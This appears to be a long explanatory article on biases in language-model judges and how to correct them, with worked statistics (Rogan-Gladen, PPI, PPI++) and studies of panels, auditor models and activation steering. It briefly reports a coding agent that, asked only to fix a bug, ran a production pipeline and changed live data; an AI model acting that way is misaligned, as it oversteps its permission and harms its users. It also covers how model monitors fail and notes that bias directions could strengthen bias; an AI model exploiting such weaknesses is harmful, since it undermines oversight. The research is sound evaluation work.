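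A judge may also favour its own answers without recognising them. A reader's comment on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests that a judge in effect answers the question again and compares the results. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and, as judge, repeats 15 of those mistakes. It will accept those 15 wrong answers, while a different model that repeats only 5 of the mistakes will accept 5. Hiding which model wrote the answers wouldn't remove this bias, because it comes from the shared mistakes.

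### Inside a biased judge

All of these tests change the input and check how the verdict changes. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) also looked at what happens inside the judge between input and verdict. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that did not change the content, such as a note that 87 percent of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

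Unfavourable cues changed scores far more than favourable ones. On average, they lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.85, while the favourable cues that raised scores added only 0.02 and 0.24. Some favourable cues lowered scores. With Llama, a note that 92 percent of reviewers had found an answer helpful lowered its score by about half a point, compared with 1.56 points for the note about dissatisfied reviewers. A claim that the answer had been carefully revised was the only favourable cue that clearly raised Llama's scores, by about 0.8.

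As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Xu and colleagues recorded these activations in three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, for the same answer with and without a cue. If each list had only two numbers, the plain answer might give 2 and 5, and the version with the cue 4 and 4. The researchers call the resulting shift, here 2 and −1, a direction. They estimated a direction for each kind of bias from the answers whose scores had clearly changed with the cue.

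To test whether these directions cause bias or merely accompany it, Xu and colleagues added a bias's direction to the judge's activations for a plain answer. In the middle and later layers, this changed the score as if the cue were there. When they subtracted the direction from the activations for an answer with the cue, the score returned to near its original level. Random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different bias worked better than a random one but only about half as well as the right one, so the biases seem to share part of their mechanism. The experiment shows that these directions can produce and undo biased scores, though Xu and colleagues point out that a cue may also affect the judge in other ways.

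*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) also locates directions for position and length bias in open models and uses them to switch the bias off. It warns that someone could use the same directions to strengthen it.

Activations can also help predict which verdicts to distrust. Xu and colleagues trained a simple formula on six sets of questions and tested it on three others. Given one answer whose score a cue had lowered and one whose score had not dropped, the formula identified the lowered one 82 percent of the time. A language model that read only the text did so about 63 percent of the time. The retailer could send the verdicts with the highest predicted risk to a person. But the researchers had planted the cues in these tests, and the formula may do worse on biases that arise naturally. It also requires the judge's activations, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

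## Reducing bias: order swaps, instructions, panels and second judges

Position bias has the simplest remedy. The evaluator shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders, counts a win only when the same answer wins twice, and records a tie when the verdict reverses. This doubles the number of calls to the judge and does not change most other biases.

### Judging both orders

In the retailer's 100 pairs of refund conversations, version A of the agent won in both orders 45 times, and the verdict changed with the order 30 times. If each reversal counts as half a win for each side, A's win rate is 60 percent, midway between its win rates in the two fixed orders. Showing each pair once in random order would also give about 60 percent on average, with half as many judge calls. The second pass is worthwhile if the retailer wants to know which 30 verdicts depended on the order, so that a person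 can review those pairs.

A swap can't remove a bias that comes from the answers themselves. A judge that likes bullet points likes them in either position.

### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik compared nine strategies on five judges. The baseline was a minimal prompt, and the others were an order swap, a rubric of five criteria, an instruction to reason step by step before the verdict, a majority vote over three runs of one model, a panel from several model families, a reference answer, and two combinations. The cheaper combination put the rubric and the reasoning instruction into one prompt and ran it in both orders.

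The judges scored 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. They also scored 375 pairs built to measure the biases. The table shows the judges' agreement with the labels for the baseline and four strategies. Bold marks changes from the baseline that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

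| Benchmark and judge | Baseline | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Cheaper combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | **65.2%** | **69.5%** |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | **71.0%** |
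| LLMBar, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | **76.0%** | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| LLMBar, Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | **87.0%** | 78.0% |
| LLMBar, GPT-4o | 73.4% | **62.3%** | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| LLMBar, Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | **60.0%** | 58.5% | 70.5% | **53.5%** |
| LLMBar, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The correction matters because 20 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce one false success on average even if no strategy worked. Soumik used the Holm-Bonferroni method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. On MT-Bench, five gains had p-values below 0.05, and three remained significant after the correction: the cheaper combination for Claude and for Flash, and reasoning first for Claude. Two passages in the paper give the number as two, but three is correct because the p-value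 for reasoning first with Claude is 0.0009, below the third threshold of 0.0028.

The effects of the order swap for Flash (p = 0.004) and the combination for Llama (p = 0.011) did not remain significant. Gemini Pro and GPT-4o showed no detectable gain from any method, although 400 pairs are too few to detect gains smaller than 4 or 5 points.

Flash with the cheaper combination is roughly level with the frontier judges in agreement, and it costs about a tenth of a cent per verdict, against 1.5 cents for Claude. Soumik's main practical claim is that it beats them, but its lead is 1.5 points and each figure has a margin of about 5.

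On LLMBar, every judge scores lower with the order swap, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Much of this loss probably comes from the scoring. A verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie, and a tie never matches the label because every LLMBar pair has a better answer. GPT-4o was right in the original order on 73.4 percent of pairs and in both orders on 62.3 percent, so it was right only in the original order on about 11.1 percent. If it has little position bias, it should be right only in the swapped order about equally often, which means that roughly a fifth of its verdicts depended on the order. Half a point for each of these ties would bring its score back to 73.4 percent.

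People rate some MT-Bench pairs as ties. A judge that rarely calls ties can match those ratings if a verdict that reverses when the answers are swapped counts as a tie. An evaluator who knows that every pair has a better answer should instead give each answer half a point when the verdict reverses, or have a person decide those pairs.

The swap also matters more than a position bias of at most 0.04 suggests, because Soumik measured that bias on pairs of identical answers, where a judge can easily see that neither is better. On real MT-Bench pairs, the plain swap resulted in ties for Claude on 32.8 percent, though Claude may have declared some of those ties itself rather than reversing its verdict. The cheaper combination reduced the share to 12.5 percent because verdicts reversed less often with the fuller prompt.

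### Instructions and plain text

Style was a much larger problem than position in the same experiment. Soumik measures style bias as the share of verdicts favouring the markdown version minus the share favouring plain prose with the same content. It was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. People may also find markdown easier to read, so two annotators compared 30 of the pairs as a small check. They favoured markdown 57 percent of the time on average, well below the 73 to 97 percent for every judge except GPT-4o.

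The order swap changed the style score by at most 0.06. Asking for reasoning first lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro, but required some extra output. No strategy reduced the preference for length in all the judges.

The cheaper combination raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points but also raised its style bias slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Better agreement therefore doesn't show that a remedy has removed a bias. The human labels may reward the same surface features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), predictors that used only the surface form of two answers reproduced 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that stopped responding to those features could agree with people less often. The evaluator has to measure the bias again after each change, with the same rewrites that revealed it.

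Soumik recommends telling the judge to ignore formatting or removing it before judging. The instruction adds only one sentence to the prompt, but it wasn't one of the nine strategies, so the study didn't measure how well it works. It can also overcorrect, as the notes on rigour did when they led models to mark down sound proofs. Removing the formatting is more reliable because the judge never sees it. A short program can strip headings, bold type and bullet marks from both answers, although a list will still read like a list. This is the wrong approach if formatting matters to the customer, who may find numbered steps for returning a kettle helpful.

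### Adjusting for length afterwards

If a judge still favours long answers, an evaluator can adjust the win rate after judging. Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024. Their method estimates how much a difference in length changes the chance of winning, then calculates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

Suppose the retailer compares a new version of its agent with the old one on 200 pairs. The new version's reply is longer in 150 pairs and wins 105 of them (70 percent). It is shorter in the other 50 and wins 20 (40 percent). Its raw win rate is 62.5 percent (125 of 200), but giving the two groups equal weight lowers it to 55 percent. A regression makes the same adjustment using exact word counts instead of two groups.

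The adjustment needs no further calls, but it doesn't distinguish padding from substance. If the new version's replies are longer because they explain when the money will arrive, the adjustment removes credit the agent earned. It also needs some pairs in which the new version's reply is shorter. If the new version's replies are longer in all 200 pairs, the data contain no comparison at equal length, and the adjusted figure depends entirely on the shape of the curve the analyst chose.

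### Changing the judge

A team worried about self-preference can choose a judge from another model family. This costs nothing extra per verdict, but the new judge needs its own test against human ratings, and it may still resemble the tested model. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that language model judges significantly favoured search results ranked by language models. If judges favour the work of language models in general, switching to another family won't remove that bias.

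Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied the effect of replacing a judge while keeping everything else the same. They followed two upgrade paths, one through four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other through four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. Each model judged 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, 894 from PandaLM and 1,997 from Chatbot Arena, and marked 200 single answers to technical questions.

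Of 18 tests between neighbouring models, only two showed an improvement that remained significant after correction. Both came from increasing Qwen from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised its accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3 to 61.7 percent and also improved it on Chatbot Arena. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen was no better than the smallest (76.9 against 77.9 percent). Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on any set of pairs. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 was the most accurate judge on LLMBar, MiniMax M2.7 on PandaLM, and Xiaomi's mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena.

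More accurate judges were less biased on LLMBar. The smallest Qwen reversed 32 percent of its verdicts when the answers changed places, while MiniMax M2.7 still reversed 14.7 percent. Switching to a more accurate judge therefore does not remove the need for the order swap.

Two judges with the same accuracy aren't interchangeable. If each is right on 80 of 100 refund transcripts, they may be wrong about different ones and disagree on as many as 40. A change of judge can also look like a change in the agent. The judge described at the start, which rejects 70 percent of bad conversations, gave the retailer's agent a pass rate of 82 percent. A judge that rejected 90 percent of them and passed as many good ones would give the same agent 78 percent, so switching to this better judge would make the agent appear to have got worse.

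The retailer can avoid this by keeping the same version of its judge, or by rescoring saved transcripts with the new judge and starting a new line on the chart. It should save the transcripts either way, because suppliers retire old models.

### What a panel adds

A panel averages the marks of several judges or takes a majority vote. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of k judges has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², and divides the total by k²:

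variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/k]

With five judges and r = 0.6, the bracket is 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68. Averaging independent judges would divide the variance by their number, so this panel reduces variance as much as 1/0.68, or about 1.5, independent judges would. Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so no panel with r = 0.6 can match more than about 1.7 independent judges.

| Correlation of errors | Worth of 3 judges | Worth of 5 judges | Limit for any number |
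|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The formula covers only the scatter of the errors. If every judge gives half a point too much on average, the panel does too.

Running one judge several times is the weakest kind of panel. When Yang, Hou and Yang sampled the same Qwen model repeatedly on LLMBar, its errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. A statistical model that includes this correlation typically predicted the accuracy of majority votes on LLMBar to within 0.8 points, while predictions that assumed independent errors were off by 7.8. By the same calculation, five votes from a judge that is right 80 percent of the time would be right 94 percent of the time if the errors were independent, but only 81 percent at a correlation of 0.7 and barely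 more than 80 percent at 0.95. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

Combining different models can still help. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate, on a scale of 1 to 10, the severity of failures planted in 2,904 records of coding agents. Averaging ratings from different models consistently worked better than averaging repeated runs of one model. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 among Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable pattern.

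The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.92, while the cost per record rose from $0.42 to $0.89. These gains are upper limits, because Apollo Research chose the best combinations on the same data it used to score them. Other models also produced the reference ratings, so the figures partly measure agreement among models. A cheaper pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, cost $0.044 per record, barely more than Flash alone.

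Two records show when averaging works. In one, an agent committed a website token that was public by design, and the reference severity was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, Opus 4.8 gave it 3 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. Their average of 3.7 is closer to the reference than GPT-5.5's score but further from it than the other two. In the other record, an agent that had been asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference was 8, and the same three models gave 6, 5 and 7. All three scores were too low, so their average of 6 had to be too low as well.

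An evaluator needs questions with known answers to see whether a panel's members share their mistakes. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, advises discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But good judges also agree when they are all correct, so Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, look only at errors.

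Suppose two models each miss 10 percent of the questions at some level of difficulty. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 1 percent of the questions. If they both miss 4 percent, the excess is 3 percentage points. Kuai and colleagues average this excess over all questions and give more weight to easy ones, where two competent models would not be expected to fail together. For multiple-choice questions, a second measure tests whether the models pick the same wrong option more often than that option's general appeal would explain.

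Across 18 models from six families, the two measures correlated with how much a judge over-endorsed another model's answers (0.508 and 0.520). The correlations were weaker on a separate set of maths problems (0.441 and 0.457). This fits the earlier explanation that shared mistakes cause self-preference.

Kuai and colleagues then gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped with those of the other judges or of the model under test. Compared with a majority vote, accuracy rose by 3.5 points and the share of accepted answers that were right rose by 2.6 points. They also gave more weight to more accurate judges, which may explain some of the gain.

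When all the judges are biased in the same direction, changing the voting rule can reduce bias more than adding judges. The four-judge veto did so in the Singapore study of programming feedback, which AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* also describes. With strict judges, the same veto would reject good work.

### A second judge that audits the first

Panel members usually work separately. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) instead gave one model's reasoning and answer to a second model, the auditor, which made the final decision. The auditor's prompt didn't mention bias. The first model, always Qwen 2.5 72B, answered multiple-choice questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology, each with a misleading cue: a claim about what most people chose, an expert's endorsement, an irrelevant remark, or the user's own opinion. Each type of cue appeared with 200 questions.

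The table shows the share of right answers. The averages cover all four cues.

| Second model | Working alone, average | As auditor, average | As auditor, majority cue | As auditor, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen 2.5 72B alone) | 77.6% | – | 83.0% (no audit) | 65.5% (no audit) |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% | 88.7% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% | 57.5% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
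| DeepSeek V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% | 41.5% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% | 40.0% | 71.5% |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 resisted the cues best on its own but was the worst auditor. GPT-4o was the best auditor overall, but slightly worse than no auditor when the cue was the user's opinion. Kimi's fall to 40 percent is odd, because it got 87.5 percent of those questions right on its own and the answers it read were mostly correct. An evaluator who sees such a drop should read the raw replies before blaming the model's judgment, because counting unreadable verdicts as wrong could produce the same drop.

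Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose an auditor for each cue and tested the choices on the other half. They chose GLM-5 for the user's opinion and GPT-4o for the other cues. Accuracy was 88.4 percent, compared with 82.4 percent when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5 percent with no audit. The whole advantage over using only GPT-4o came from the user's opinion cue, where accuracy rose from 63 to 87 percent. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a difference of 24 points on about 100 questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

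Applying the rule requires knowing which bias is present, and real transcripts don't come with that label. An audit also roughly doubles the response time. It isn't clearly better than replacing the judge, since Kimi alone averaged 88.6 percent with a single call. In a separate test on pairs of answers where the user stated a preference, using GPT-4o as auditor raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.5 to 53 percent, but GPT-4o alone reached 58.5 percent. An audit makes most sense when a team can't change its first judge, for example because of a contract or rules on where data may go.

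Debate between judges can be similarly misleading. Yang, Hou and Yang had Qwen 3 4B and GLM-5.1 debate for several rounds. The pair reached 89.7 percent on LLMBar, but GLM-5.1 alone had scored 90.0. Their program had also counted unreadable verdicts in the opening round as votes for the first answer without logging them, so they don't attribute the changes to debate.

### Training a judge against bias

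A team with access to a model's weights can reduce its bias through further training. Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, made training pairs in which the worse answer has a tempting feature, such as an invented citation or a confident tone. They used reinforcement learning for judges that write out a verdict. For models that return only a score, they used contrastive learning, which teaches a model to separate good answers from tempting bad ones. They report that both methods reduced bias and largely preserved general accuracy.

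The training pairs and the benchmark use the same list of 12 biases, so the result is weaker evidence about biases outside that list. General training in judging isn't enough, since Prometheus 7B had it and still did worse on the benchmark than most judges without it. This remedy also takes the most work up front. The team has to build the training data, train the new judge and test it from scratch, which is worthwhile only if the judge will score a great many outputs.

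### Auditing the repaired judge

Google's guidance of October 2026 offers a routine for checking a judge, whichever remedies a team has used. According to Lagonsin, it has three parts:

- **Internal stability.** The team has the judge score the same output several times and calculates the variance. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- **Agreement with people.** The team compares the judge with human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa.
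- **Several judges.** Separate evaluators each score one criterion, so that polished writing can't raise the mark for accuracy (a halo effect). At least two different models also score the same output, and the team watches for divergence between them.

For the retailer's four criteria and two models, the third part requires eight calls per transcript. At the prices given earlier, one pass over 1,000 transcripts would cost between about $4 and $120 if each call includes the whole transcript. A simpler design may work as well. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a testing tool from RAND, cites recent studies in which a simple rubric-based judge matched or beat more complex methods at far lower cost.

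Google suggests that consensus between models can reveal falling quality without immediate human review. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is only weak reassurance because models can make the same errors, and so is stability, as Qwen 3 8B showed. The three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, don't include a counterfactual test, so a team should add the order swaps and rewrites.

It should also check that the judge still responds to changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested seven judges at a setting where surface changes rarely altered their verdicts. They scored 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responding to real changes in content. They tended to detect when a claim covered more cases, but mostly missed it when a claim became more definite. For the retailer, an example of the second kind of change is replacing "your refund should arrive by Friday"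 with "your refund will arrive by Friday". Only the "will" version is a promise, but a judge that has learned to ignore wording might pass both.

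## Correcting the reported score with a small set of human labels

A judge still makes mistakes after a team has reduced its bias, so the pass rate it produces is usually wrong. The team can correct that rate without changing the judge if it has a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have scored.

Suppose the judge passes 600 of 1,000 refund transcripts, a raw score of 0.60. The retailer draws another 200 transcripts at random from the same pool, and its staff and the judge both score them. The staff call 100 of them good and 100 bad. The judge passes 90 of the good ones and rejects 70 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7.

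### Working back from the raw score

Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good transcripts and wrongly passes a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones:

expected raw score = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + 1 − q₀

For this judge, the expected raw score is 0.6θ + 0.3. An agent that handled every conversation badly would score 0.30, and a perfect agent would score 0.90. The raw score is too high when the true rate θ is below 0.75 and too low when it is above.

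Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 as a way to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (raw score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50

The agent handled half of the conversations well, not 60 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this estimate to judges and add a confidence interval. Its variance is approximately

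[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the raw score, n is the 1,000 judged transcripts, and m₀ and m₁ are the 100 bad and 100 good ones in the calibration set. The three terms in the bracket are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.00275, and 1.96 times its square root gives a 95 percent margin of 0.103. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.60. Running the judge on a million more transcripts would shrink only the first term, and the margin would still be 0.089.

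The denominator before squaring, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs. If J were 0.1, a one-point error in the raw score would move the estimate by ten points.

The formula can also give impossible answers. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch of an agent's work where human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula then gives a corrected count that is zero or negative, whatever the judge's error rates.

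The frequency of rare events is hard to estimate even with a good judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8 percent. If it called 5 percent of all pairs similar, correcting for these error rates would lower the share to 2.2 percent. But if its true specificity were 95 percent, the corrected share would be zero, and 94 dissimilar pairs are too few to tell the two specificities apart.

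### Correcting by the average error

The retailer can also estimate the pass rate from the 200 human labels alone. The staff passed half of the 200 items, so the estimate is 0.5, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/200), or 0.069. This margin is a third narrower than the Rogan-Gladen margin, so in this example the retailer would do better to ignore the judge than to correct its score with the Rogan-Gladen method.

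Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same data differently. It takes the raw score on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set:

PPI estimate = p − (j − h) = 0.60 − (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.50

Here j is the judge's pass rate on the 200 labelled transcripts, of which it passed 120 (90 good and 30 bad), and h is the staff's pass rate on the same transcripts. The method works without information about which kind of mistake the judge makes.

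The variance of the corrected score is p(1 − p)/n + v/m, where m is the number of human labels, here 200, and v is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and the human one. That difference is 1 for the 30 bad transcripts the judge passed, −1 for the 10 good ones it failed, and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.10, so v is 40/200 − 0.10², or 0.19. The margin of error is 0.068, barely smaller than the margin from the human labels alone.

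The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in the draw:

PPI++ estimate = h + λ(p − j)

Suppose the random sample had contained 110 good transcripts and 90 bad ones. The staff would pass 55 percent and the judge 63 percent (99 good and 27 bad). Since the judge passes only 60 percent of the large set, the labelled sample probably contained slightly too many good transcripts, so PPI++ lowers the staff's figure by λ times three percentage points.

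The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones:

λ = [covariance of human and judge verdicts / variance of judge verdicts] × n/(n + m)

In the original example, λ is (0.15/0.24) × (1,000/1,200), or 0.52. The method ignores the judge when λ is 0 and is plain PPI when λ is 1. Choosing the best value reduces the margin to 0.057.

The last column of the table gives the number of human labels that would reach the same margin without a judge.

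| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | What the 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.50 | 0.103 | 91 labels |
| Human labels alone | 0.50 | 0.069 | 200 labels |
| PPI | 0.50 | 0.068 | 210 labels |
| PPI++ | 0.50 | 0.057 | 291 labels |

Using the judge therefore improves the retailer's estimate about as much as 90 extra labels would, but a poor choice of method loses that gain. Rogan-Gladen does badly because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the pass rate directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that Rogan-Gladen is less precise than PPI in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and shows that PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for pass-or-fail verdicts. A maximum-likelihood fit, which estimates the pass rate and both error rates together from all the data,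 is equally precise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into a constrained fit of this kind.

PPI also works for grades from 1 to 5, with average grades in place of pass rates. The Rogan-Gladen approach needs an error rate for every way of confusing one grade with another, or 30 rates for a six-point scale. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades when scoring 1,000 papers, 50 of which deserved the lowest of six grades. The judge gave that grade to about 40 papers. Correcting the count with 200 labels raised it to about 54 but doubled the standard error.

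All of these methods correct an average but don't change individual verdicts. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a small set of human labels to adjust individual scores, accounting for features such as an answer's length. The retailer would need a method like this to decide which customers to call back.

### Where the labels come from

Lee and colleagues still recommend the Rogan-Gladen estimator because it can remain unbiased when the calibration set has a different mix of good and bad outputs from the data being scored.

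Suppose the retailer reuses 200 labels from last spring, when the agent handled 75 percent of conversations well. The calibration set then has 150 good transcripts and 50 bad ones. With the same error rates, the judge passes 135 of the good transcripts and 15 of the bad ones, or 75 percent overall, which matches the human rate. PPI therefore estimates an average error of zero and leaves the new raw score at 0.60. PPI++ does worse, at about 0.68, because it starts from the old human rate. Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.50, since a judge's error rates on good and on bad outputs don't depend on the mix of the two.

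Rogan-Gladen requires the judge to accept the same share of good outputs, and reject the same share of bad ones, in the human-labeled set as in the outputs under evaluation. PPI requires the judge's average error to be the same in both, which is ensured by drawing the labeled set at random from the outputs under evaluation. Chen and colleagues assume such a draw and leave shifts in the data for later work.

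Their real-data test had people's votes on Claude Opus 4's answers against those of three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each opponent. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90 percent intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 |
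| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

An interval 0.76 wide is nearly uninformative, because a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1. The uncorrected score had a narrow interval, but for some combinations of judge and opponent that interval never contained the true rate.

These conditions were hard for any correction, because the judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 and each calibration set had only 41 to 49 labels. Those labels alone would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the ordinary formula. So even PPI++ seems to have produced an interval no narrower than the labels alone would have given, although in large samples it can't do worse than they do.

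Lee and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models. They estimated win rates for six older models with GPT-4.1 mini as judge. Over 100 random splits, the Rogan-Gladen correction reduced the bias for every model. Its 95 percent intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide and contained the true rate 95 to 99 percent of the time. But random splits keep the mix of good and bad outputs the same, so this test doesn't cover the case where the mix changes, which is when Lee and colleagues prefer the method. They showed its advantage in that case only in a simulation, where the judge's error rates stayed constant by design.

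The Rogan-Gladen correction beats using the human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85.4 percent, or the correction won't help at any pass rate. If both are 90 percent, it helps when the true pass rate is between 17 and 83 percent. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

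The two groups' results are compatible. A team that can label a fresh random sample should use PPI++. A team that only has old labels, from a time when the pass rate was different, needs Rogan-Gladen and some reason to think the judge's error rates have stayed the same. It is doubtful that they have if the new conversations are harder, since a judge may miss more failures in a long, complicated complaint than in a simple one.

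### Error rates for each model

A judge's errors can depend on which agent's output it reads, for instance because of the agent's style or mistakes that the agent and judge share. An evaluator comparing two agents can halve the labelling by measuring the judge's errors on only one of them, but the resulting correction may be wrong for the other.

Suppose agents A and B each handle 50 percent of conversations well. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, perhaps because B sounds more confident when it is wrong. The raw scores are then 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B. With 1,000 transcripts each, an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.02, even though the agents perform equally well.

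Correcting B's score with A's error rates increases B's false lead from 5 points to 8, because the estimate for B becomes (0.65 + 0.70 − 1)/0.6, or 0.58. With B's own specificity of 0.60, the estimate is (0.65 + 0.60 − 1)/0.5, or 0.50.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such differences in practice. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The table gives J for each combination.

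| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were far worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and both differences are too large to attribute to chance. Since Mistral's judge had the same trouble as Google's, the cause is probably something in Gemma's answers rather than a bias toward a related model. One comparison that used the same calibration for both models found a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive.

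Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference includes zero, that doesn't prove that sharing calibration across models is safe, because a small calibration set gives a wide interval. The check also requires labels for each model, which cancels most of the reduction in labeling that sharing provides.

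A judge's scores need correcting even when it agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many biased judges and counted how often a standard test reported a difference between two equally good systems, which should happen 5 percent of the time. For ratings on a scale, these false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call almost perfect. This is likely because even a small constant bias looks statistically significant when a judge's scores have little random scatter. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but judges with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false alarms about 37 percent of the time. With a PPI correction, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5 percent.

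### Why a judge rarely doubles the labels

In the worked example, PPI++ made 200 labels worth 291. More judged transcripts would help a little. The limit depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones:

largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

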